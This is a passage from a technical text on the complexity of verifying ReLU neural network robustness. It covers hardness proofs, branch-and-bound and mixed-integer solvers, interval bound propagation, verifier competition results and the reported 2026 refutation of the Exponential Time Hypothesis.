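The clause network has only one hidden layer, so shallow networks are no escape, at least when the perturbation ball is a box.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on every set of inputs that contains a small ball. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the input set being a box. Earlier proofs had needed either several outputs or an unlimited number of layers.

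Their work connects ReLU networks with cuts in graphs, and the maximum-cut network from the last section is a good way to see how. Give each edge of a graph a weight, which may be negative, and let the network compute the weighted sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges. Take three points with inputs 0, 0.4 and 1. The output is then

0.4 × (weight of the cut between point 1 and the other two) + 0.6 × (weight of the cut between point 3 and the other two).

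For any inputs, the output is a sum of cut weights with nonnegative coefficients, so it can be positive only if some cut has positive weight. Conversely, if such a cut exists, setting the inputs on one side of it to 1 and the others to 0 makes the output positive. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of positive weight is NP-hard.

This network has no constant terms, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to the origin as we like. Whether it is positive somewhere in a ball around the origin therefore doesn't depend on the ball's size or shape.

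### Few inputs

A network with few inputs has far fewer on/off patterns than its number of neurons suggests. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, while 100 neurons have 2^100 conceivable patterns. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons per layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all the pieces and solves a linear program on each, which takes polynomial time if d and ℓ are fixed.

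Fixing the number of inputs, d, does not help much in practice, because d is in the exponent. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have about 2 × 10^13 linear pieces, and even MNIST's small images need 784 inputs.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of N, the length of the instance in bits. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in at most f(d) × N^c steps, where c is a constant and f can be any function of d. If N is 1,000 and d is 10, then 2^d × N² is about 10^9, whereas N^d is 10^30.

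The 2026 paper shows that verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in this sense. For networks with ℓ layers, deciding whether the output can be positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems, each contained in the next, and complexity theorists believe that even W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. A typical example is finding a clique of a given size in a graph, which is a group of points in which every two share an edge.

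The proof for one hidden layer starts from a version of the clique problem in which every point has a colour and the clique must contain one point of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a point. Take three colours and number the points like this:

| Colour | Numbers of its points |
|---|---|
| red | 1, 2 |
| green | 4, 8 |
| blue | 13, 21 |

No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so a sum identifies the pair. For example, if the red and green inputs add up to 6, they must stand for points 2 and 4. The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes, each made of three ReLUs and at most 1 high. There is a spike wherever an input equals the number of a point of its colour, and another wherever two inputs add up to the sum for an edge. With three colours and three pairs of colours, the output reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if the graph has a clique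 of the required kind. Otherwise at least one spike is missing for every choice of inputs, and the output is at most 5. If we make this output the rival's score and give the correct class a constant score of 5.5, the worst-case margin is −0.5 if the clique exists and at least 0.5 if it doesn't.

This is harder than an ordinary NP-hardness proof because the number of inputs may depend only on the size of the clique, not on the size of the graph. The idea is more direct for deeper networks. Each further layer can evaluate one more level of "and" or "or" in a logic formula, so the complexity class rises with the number of layers.

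These results assume that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### One input and four neurons per layer

If the number of layers is unlimited, even a single input is enough for NP-hardness. Froese and colleagues prove this without limiting the layers' width, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves it for networks with only four neurons per layer. Those networks are very deep, because their number of layers grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

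The single input holds the truth assignment in the base-4 encoding from the last section, with 1 for true and 3 for false. An input whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and an input whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. No valid input lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the function that reads the digit can climb from 1 to 3 there. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

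Suppose X1 is true and X2 is false, so the input is 0.13 in base 4, or 7/16. The network reads the first digit, 1, and computes 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which is 0.3 in base 4, so the next digit is in front. The network also appends each digit to the end after reading it, so 0.13 becomes 0.31 and then 0.13 again, ready for the next clause.

The network uses a second number to record which clauses are true. At the start of each clause, it divides this number by 4, which moves the earlier results into later digits, and adds 3/4. At the first true literal in the clause, it subtracts the 3/4. At the end, the number is 0 only if every clause is true.

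As in the earlier constructions, the difficulty is handling inputs that do not encode an assignment. The "fractal gadget" of the title is a function that gives 4x − 1 if the first base-4 digit of x is 1, 4x − 3 if it is 3, and 1 otherwise. Applying it n times gives 0 exactly at the 2^n encodings of n variables. A ReLU network cannot compute this function exactly, because it jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the construction replaces each jump with a very steep slope. The slopes produce false zeros, all close to shorter strings of digits, and another part of the network maps these inputs to points near valid encodings. The network's output is then 0 at some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 at every input if it is not.

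The slopes have to be so steep that, for eight variables and eight clauses, each one fits into an interval of width 4^−218, or about 10^−131. Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1/4 − 10^−131 to 1/4, so these networks work only in exact arithmetic. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover narrow networks with weights that a computer would normally store.

The problem is no easier with five or more neurons per layer, since the extra neurons can be left unused. The question is still open for two or three neurons per layer with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper also applies Håstad's gap to narrow networks, showing that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the smallest output to within a small constant times the number of clauses.

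### Random noise in the weights

Some problems have hard instances that become easy under almost any disturbance. The best-known example is solving linear programs with the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially built programs but is fast on average if we add a little random noise to the numbers in any program. This kind of study is called smoothed analysis, in which an adversary can choose any instance and the running time is averaged only over the noise.

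Soltanalian asked whether noise helps in the same way with ReLU networks. In his model, every weight and constant term gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the noisy values are rounded to a fine grid and cut off at −2 and 2. The perturbation ball stays the same. Soltanalian proves that if a sound and complete verifier ran in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of bits and 1/σ, whatever network the noise was added to, then every problem in NP would be in BPP. BPP is the class of problems solvable by a randomised algorithm in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists think that BPP equals P, so NP being contained in BPP is about as unlikely as P = NP.

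The theorem already holds at the fixed noise level σ = 2^−11, about 0.0005, and the proof depends on the gap between satisfiable formulas and those that are far from satisfiable. If the correct class's score is set halfway between the two cases, at 19k/60, the worst-case margin is −k/60 in the first case and at least k/60 in the second. The noise has to move the output by k/60, or about 0.017k, to change the answer.

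Random noise in the weights rarely changes the answer. Soltanalian works out how far a change in each weight can move the output, and these effects add up to at most 23k. A Gaussian change has an average size of about 0.8σ, so with σ = 2^−11 the expected total is at most 23k × 0.8 × 2^−11, or about 0.009k, roughly half of what is needed to change the answer. Because the total is a sum of many independent terms, it is seldom far from its average, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−k/8). With k = 64 clauses, the smallest number the proof uses, this is about 0.0003.

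This gives a randomised algorithm for satisfiability, which builds the clause network, adds the noise, and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. If the verifier finds an adversarial input, the algorithm answers that the formula is satisfiable. The algorithm can be wrong because the noise changed the answer, the verifier ran out of time, or a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The last two each have a probability of at most 1/100, so the total error probability is far below 1/3.

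The ordinary reduction would not have been enough, because the formula may miss satisfiability by a single clause. The two margins then stay at −1/6 and 1/6 however large the network is, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrates this with networks built from copies of the eight-clause block. As the number of blocks rose from one to 128, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 if every block contributed to the gap, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one did.

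Stronger noise eventually breaks the construction. At σ = 0.042, the answer was still correct in about 70% of trials with one block and 99% with 128. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum in a consistent direction, and adding more blocks no longer brought the success rate close to 100%. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee that covers small noise, but leaves open what happens when the noise is a sizeable fraction of the weights.

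### What makes some networks easy

Several kinds of network have a worst-case margin that is easy to compute, and the reasons are instructive.

If a network has no ReLUs, or if no ReLU can switch within the perturbation ball, the margin against each rival class is an affine function w·x + b. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε in the maximum norm is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. For example, if the margin is 1 + 2·x1 − 3·x2, the centre is (0, 0) and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 1 − 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The exact minimum is still practical to compute when only a few neurons are unstable, meaning that they can be either on or off within the ball. Ten unstable neurons give 2^10 = 1,024 cases, and each case is a linear program.

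Even affine networks become hard to verify if their weights are uncertain. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether any choice of weights within small given ranges, together with some input, can lead to a forbidden output. This problem is no longer linear, because unknown weights are multiplied by unknown inputs. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least NP-hard. Soltanalian's noise, by contrast, is fixed before the verifier starts.

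Networks with one neuron per layer are easy because each layer passes on a single number, and each step either never decreases or never increases as that number grows. The whole network is therefore monotone in the affine combination of inputs that its first neuron computes. The margin is lowest where this combination is smallest or largest, so two evaluations are enough. A wider network is also easy if its margin never decreases when any input rises, because the minimum is then at the corner where all inputs are lowest. Wurm shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete in general, so in practice one would build monotonicity in, for example through the signs of the weights.

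Convexity is the most useful of these properties. If a network computes the margin against one rival and all its weights after the first layer are at least 0, the margin is convex in the input, and a linear program finds its minimum. The program replaces each equation y = max(0, z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. This allows y to be larger than max(0, z), but a larger y never lowers the margin, so the minimum is still exact.

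The margin itself must be convex, however, and convex scores do not guarantee this. The maximum-cut network has a convex rival score and a constant score for the correct class, so its margin is concave. The minimum over the box is therefore at a corner, and finding that corner is NP-hard. A classifier built from one convex network per class has the same problem, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex.

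Froese and colleagues prove that if a network is convex in this way, its Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the output can change, can be computed in polynomial time when distances are in the L1 norm. They also show that checking whether a network is convex is easy with one hidden layer but hard with two or more.

### Constructed networks and trained ones

Every proof above builds its networks from formulas or graphs, and nobody trains networks like these. None of the proofs provides a single network on which every fast method fails, because for any one network there is a fast program with the answer already written in. The proofs show that each fast method fails on some network, but those failures may all be on networks that no training run would produce.

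The hardness papers mostly avoid overstating what their results imply for practical networks. Soltanalian writes that the theorem "does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard". He adds that it does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on real data, and that fast algorithms may exist for networks with few unstable neurons, special architectures or margins that training has enlarged. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* does not claim to offer practical methods for large models, but it describes its result as a statement about realistic networks, on the grounds that very deep architectures also repeat layers of fixed width. That description seems too generous, because real architectures have far more than four neurons per layer and their weights have nothing like the precision that the construction needs.

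On trained networks, measured bounds are much tighter than in the worst case. Weng and colleagues compared the radius from their fast bounds on small networks with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input, computed with Reluplex. The exact distance was two to three times as large, and the bounds took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. This ratio is not guaranteed for other networks, but a training method does not need a bound that is tight on every network. Because training adjusts the weights, it can favour networks on which its own bound is tight.

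## How long exact computation takes, in theory and in practice

Once we fix the on/off state of every ReLU, we can quickly find the lowest margin for that combination by solving a linear program. The running time of an exact method therefore depends mainly on how many combinations it has to examine.

### Listing the linear pieces

The most direct method goes through every piece of the ball where the network is affine and solves a linear program on each. The last section's limit of about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces comes from counting layer by layer. The first hidden layer cuts the input space along at most n hyperplanes (lines for two inputs, planes for three), which make at most about n^d pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of x, so the second layer cuts that piece into at most about n^d parts, and so on through all ℓ − 1 layers of ReLUs. Froese and colleagues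 note that an algorithm can list the pieces made by n hyperplanes in time proportional to n^d, so the total time grows like the number of pieces multiplied by the polynomial time needed to solve a linear program.

In the two-neuron network, the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the square into four pieces, the four cases we worked through by hand. Larger networks can have far more. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on prototypes of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of these networks has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50. Fifty hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers produce at most about 2 × 10^38. That is far below the 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns, but a method that visits every piece could still never finish if the actual count came anywhere near 2 × 10^38.

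### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to write the worst-case margin as a mixed-integer program, for which mature general-purpose solvers exist.

Take an unstable neuron with input z and output a, and suppose we know limits l < 0 < u such that z stays between l and u throughout the ball. The program gets a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and these constraints:

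- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 0, the third constraint forces a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth together force a = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. Either way, a = ReLU(z). A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because the program can set a = z if the neuron is always on and a = 0 if it is always off.

For the two-neuron network, the whole program is to minimise 2.5 − a1 − a2, where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 = x1 + x2, and z2 = x1 − x2. Each neuron also has the constraints above, with l = −2 and u = 2.

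Mixed-integer programming is itself NP-hard, so the encoding does not make the problem easy. But if we let δ take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program that gives a lower bound on the margin. Summing the constraints a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) gives 2a ≤ z + 2, so each neuron outputs at most z/2 + 1. The two neurons together output at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is better than the −1.5 we got by treating the neurons separately, but it is still negative, so it does not certify the network.

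The limits l and u affect how tight this bound is. Limits of −4 and 4 would also be correct for both neurons, but the same calculation would give a bound of −2.5. A solver that starts from loose limits still reaches the right answer, but it usually needs more computation.

### Branch and bound on two neurons

Branch and bound repeatedly divides the problem and discards the parts that a lower bound has settled. To find the sign of the worst-case margin, it proceeds as follows:

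1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current subproblem, using some relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it contains no adversarial input.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at one or more points of the subproblem. If the margin is zero or negative at any of them, stop and report that the network is not robust.
4. If neither happens, choose an unstable neuron and split the subproblem into one case where that neuron is on and one where it is off.
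5. Stop when no subproblems are left. The network is then robust.

With the relaxation just described, the two-neuron example gives five subproblems:

| Subproblem | Highest rival score the relaxation allows | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 3 | −0.5 |
| first neuron off | 2 | +0.5 |
| first neuron on | 3 | −0.5 |
| first neuron on, second off | 2 | +0.5 |
| first neuron on, second on | 2 | +0.5 |

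The bound at the root, which covers the whole square, is −0.5, so the solver splits the first neuron. If that neuron is off, the rival's score equals the second neuron's output, which is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 and so at most 2. The bound for this case is therefore +0.5, which settles it even though the second neuron is still unstable.

If the first neuron is on, it outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the relaxation still overestimates the second. At the point (1, 1), the first neuron outputs 2. The second has input 0 and so outputs 0, but the relaxation allows it to output 1, which brings the total back to 3. The solver therefore has to split the second neuron too. This gives two of the cases we worked out by hand. The rival scores at most 2 in each, so the worst-case margin in both is +0.5.

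The search ends with three leaves, one fewer than the four pieces that enumeration would visit. Anyone can check the leaves and their bounds, so the list is a proof of robustness. Since the margin at (1, 0) is 0.5 and no leaf has a bound below 0.5, the search has also found the exact worst-case margin.

With k unstable neurons, each branch of the tree can split at most k times, so there are at most 2^k leaves. In a fully split leaf every neuron is affine, so one linear program per rival class gives the exact minimum. Solving only these leaves takes at most 2^k linear programs per rival. Solving one at every earlier node as well raises the maximum to 2^(k+1) − 1, less than double, but is meant to let the search discard most of the tree early.

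Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier solvers are forms of branch and bound, including Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, corrects the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a neuron only occasionally. Other solvers divide the input ranges instead of splitting neurons. This works well for networks with few inputs, but Bunel and colleagues found it ineffective or too computationally demanding for image networks.

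Newer solvers can also do without a linear program at each node. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain how this works in α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the field's main competition every year from 2021 to 2024. In the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 from the example, adding β·(x1 + x2) to the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0. The minimum of this sum over the whole square is therefore a lower bound on the margin in that case, and the solver no longer has to enforce the inequality. The solver improves β by gradient steps and bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Memory then becomes a limit, and in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments the adjustable numbers stored for each neuron were a bigger obstacle than the network's weights.

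### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method, but it leaves largely open how fast the running time must grow. For k unstable neurons, a method that took 2^√k steps would still not be polynomial, but it could handle 900 unstable neurons in about as many steps as a 2^k method needs for 30.

Until October 2026, researchers usually addressed such questions with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. For the clique problem, checking every group of k points in a graph with n points takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than k.

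This carries over to neural networks because Froese and colleagues built networks from the clique problem, with the number of inputs proportional to the size of the clique. If the number of layers is fixed, ETH implies that the exponent in the running time of verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The paper also shows that, for a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers. In the version of 3 September 2026, Froese and colleagues therefore called enumeration "essentially optimal" under ETH. Weng and colleagues had also used ETH to derive a corollary to their theorem on approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

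ETH turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0, once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their results in the proof language Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out constants and polynomial factors, it is

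2^(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The refutation removes the support for the running-time bounds on verification, but the bounds could still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The NP-hardness of the worst-case margin and the results on approximation and random noise are unaffected, because none of their proofs used ETH. The W[ℓ−1]-hardness of verification also stands, since it too rests on reductions. Its implications for running time depend on the assumption that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT ≠ W[1]). ETH implies this assumption, so the refutation removes one argument for it.

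### Assumptions that could replace it

One candidate, older than ETH, is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm decides every formula of length L in 2^(L^c) steps, for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because n · log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^c for any such c. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bounds based on ETH survive under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Its main theorem covers any polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT whose output is about as long as the formula.

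The clause network from the hardness proof fits this description because it has four ReLUs per clause, each with at most three inputs. If some verifier took 2^(N^0.99) steps on every network with N ReLUs, it would decide 3-SAT faster than SH allows. So if SH is true, no exact method can guarantee a running time much better than the 2^k worst case of branch and bound.

We can conclude little from this about networks with few inputs, because the clause network has an input for every variable. For those networks, FPT ≠ W[1] still rules out fixed-parameter tractability in d, but it does not by itself rule out a running time of N^√d, where N is now the length of the instance. For 100 inputs, that would be N^10 instead of N^100. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers a range of other bounds from this assumption, mostly for problems on graphs.

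A stronger assumption, the k×k Clique Hypothesis, would restore the bound on d. Szeider proposed it after the refutation. The problem is to find a clique with one point from each row of a graph whose points form a grid with k rows and k columns. Trying every choice takes about k^k steps, or 2^(k log k), and under the hypothesis no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. According to Molter, the hypothesis implies the old bound for finding a clique of size k in a larger graph. The bound for verification should then follow, because Froese and colleagues' networks need only a number of inputs proportional to k.

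It is hard to judge how much confidence these replacements deserve. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes a related conjecture about cliques and lists two other standard hypotheses that have been refuted. It also notes that fast matrix multiplication finds a clique of size k in about n^(0.75k) steps when k is divisible by 3. This is compatible with the k×k Clique Hypothesis because the exponent is still proportional to k, but it shows that an "essentially optimal" running time may still allow a smaller constant in the exponent.

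### Why the new algorithm does not help a verifier

A verifier could in principle translate a network into a logic formula and run the new algorithm on the formula, but the translation needs variables for every step of the arithmetic. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs but about 13,000 weights, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes over a thousand logic gates. The formula would have millions of variables, so even with a large reduction in the exponent, the algorithm would take far more than 2^300 steps.

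Fortnow makes this point about NP problems in general in a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The algorithm applies to k-SAT, where each clause has at most a fixed number k of literals, but it gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables.

The saving is also tiny at any realistic size. With the formula above, base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, the exponent for a million variables is still about 970,000. The actual algorithm saves nothing at this size. Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with the best running time tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any formula that could fit into a computer's memory.

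### From 300 neurons to the current competition

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' 300-neuron networks were a large step up in 2017, but the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. These figures appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest yearly competition for verifiers. The competition includes the same networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since all three ran on a graphics processor.

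The regular track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, called benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from solvers for logic formulas. When it finds that a combination of on/off states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later branch that contains it.

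The results vary a great deal between benchmarks. The last column of this table shows SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes a lower bound, without any branching:

| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| cGAN (image generators) | up to 68 million weights, 5 inputs | 17 minutes | 95% | 95% | 0% |
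| CORA (image classifiers) | seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 30 seconds | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 100 seconds | 80% | 79% | 17% |
| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional networks trained for provable robustness | 6 minutes | 63% | 55% | 18% |

The 94% describes this set of benchmarks and does not estimate how often exact verification works on networks in general. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the regular track, and many properties concern small changes or few inputs. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out questions that a standard quick bound already settles, and 18 of the 60 questions in the last benchmark in the table were chosen because α,β-CROWN had earlier timed out on them after 1,000 seconds.

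SuperSimple fell further behind α,β-CROWN in proving properties than in finding counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple had weaker hardware, so branching does not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern fits the theory, in which a non-robust network always has a short proof that it is not robust, but a robust network may have no short proof that it is.

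A tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claim that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring tools to produce proofs is a longer-term goal. For now, the main safeguard is that a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

Rounding also causes problems, because many methods are exact only for real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits. If the worst-case margin is very close to zero, two programs can evaluate the same network at the same input and get margins with opposite signs. The 2026 rules accept a counterexample as definite only if it meets the conditions exactly in one fixed reference program. If its outputs miss the conditions by at most 10^−4, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count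 as evidence against a tool that claims a proof.

### Unstable neurons matter more than size

Only unstable neurons add cases, so a network with a million neurons, ten of them unstable, can be far easier to verify than one with 300 neurons that are all unstable. The time to compute each bound also grows with the size of the network, but only polynomially.

One entry in the competition manipulates this directly. Relusplitter takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and produces a network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The result is harder to verify, and the organisers allow three times as long for it. An identity shows how such a change is possible:

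z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

If the input z of a neuron stays between 1 and 3 in the ball, the neuron is stable and outputs z. Replacing the neuron with the right-hand side leaves the output unchanged, but both new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the relaxation from the two-neuron example lets ReLU(z − 2) be as large as 1/2 while ReLU(2 − z) is 0, so the total can reach 2.5 although the true value is 2. The solver may then have to branch on the two new neurons, even though adding them did not change the function the network computes.

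The number of unstable neurons is only an upper limit on the difficulty. A solver also has less to do if the margin is large enough for a loose bound to settle the question, or if there is an adversarial input that an attack finds easily. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are unstable in every square around the origin. On a square of half-width ε, the worst-case margin is 2.5 − 2ε and the root bound is 2.5 − 3ε, which gives:

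| Half-width ε | Worst-case margin | Root bound | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | nothing after the root |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | split into three leaves |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | split into three leaves |
| 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 | find one adversarial input, such as (1.3, 0) |

Verification is hard when ε lies between the radius at which the root bound fails and the radius at which the network stops being robust. To study this effect, Bunel and colleagues varied ε on a fixed network in some of their tests, and found that the difficulty depended on ε as well as on the network's size.

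A larger perturbation radius need not make verification harder if the network has been trained for it. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at radius 2/255, the solver timed out on 6.6% of images with the standard architecture and 14.3% with a wider one. At 8/255, it timed out on 1.3% with both architectures. Part of this drop occurs because the 8/255 networks misclassify more images, which leaves fewer to verify. But the standard architecture's timeouts also fall as a share of correctly classified images, from 7.9% to 2.3%.

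Exact methods are much too slow to use inside the training loop. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes over them would require computing five million worst-case margins while the network's weights keep changing. At one second per margin, that would take 58 days. Training needs a bound that takes little longer to compute than the network's output.

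## Lower bounds that can be computed quickly

The set of scores that a network can produce on the perturbation ball usually has a complicated shape. Fast methods replace it with a relaxation, which is a larger set with a simpler shape, and minimise the margin over that. Let S be the true set and T the relaxation. The proof that this is sound takes two lines:

1. Every point of S also lies in T, so the lowest margin over T is no higher than the lowest margin over S, which is the worst-case margin.
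2. If the lowest margin over T is positive, the worst-case margin is therefore positive too.

T may also contain scores that no input produces, which make the bound loose. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) also uses such bounds to screen new inputs whose correct class is unknown. If every input within ε of x provably gets the same class as x, then x cannot be a copy, altered by at most ε, of an input that the network classifies differently. The test may flag harmless inputs, but it also flags every adversarial example within the ε limit.

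### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses boxes. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r. An affine map with weight matrix W and constant vector b turns these into

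new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If an input can deviate from its centre by at most r, a weight w turns that into a deviation of at most |w|·r, and in a box all the inputs can deviate in the worst direction at once.

ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits. The final step subtracts the highest upper limit among the rival scores from the lower limit of the correct score.

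For the two-neuron network on the square [−1, 1] by [−1, 1], the calculation goes like this:

1. The square has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).
2. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the new centre is (0, 0) and the new radius is (2, 2). Both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2.
3. After the ReLU, both outputs lie between 0 and 2.
4. The rival's score is at most 4, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

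This is the crude bound from the start, and the true worst-case margin is 0.5.

Gowal and colleagues improve the last step by merging the subtraction with the final affine layer. Suppose a neuron's output a lies between 0 and 2, the correct class scores 3a + 1, and the rival scores 2a. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 4 = −3 on the margin. Subtracting them first gives a margin of a + 1, which is at least 1. In their training experiments, merging the steps gave a small but consistent gain in verified accuracy.

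Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses two matrix multiplications per affine layer, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their radii. An ordinary evaluation uses one, so IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP is loose because a box contains no information about which neurons share inputs. In the example, the first neuron's input reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and the second's only at (1, −1). The affine layer maps the square to a diamond, the set where |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and IBP encloses this diamond in a box of twice the area. The bound of −1.5 comes from the corner (2, 2) of that box, but no point in the square maps to that corner.

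The loss can grow with every layer, even without ReLUs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) discusses this "wrapping effect", which has been known in interval arithmetic since the 1960s. In one of its examples, each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85, and adds an input of size at most ε. The pair never gets further than about 4.7ε from the origin. But IBP has to enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box, so the IBP radius grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps.

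### A triangle around each ReLU

Linear relaxations keep the affine layers exact and enlarge only the set of input-output pairs allowed at the ReLUs. For an unstable neuron with input z, output a, and limits l < 0 < u on z, the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this graph is the triangle with these three corners.

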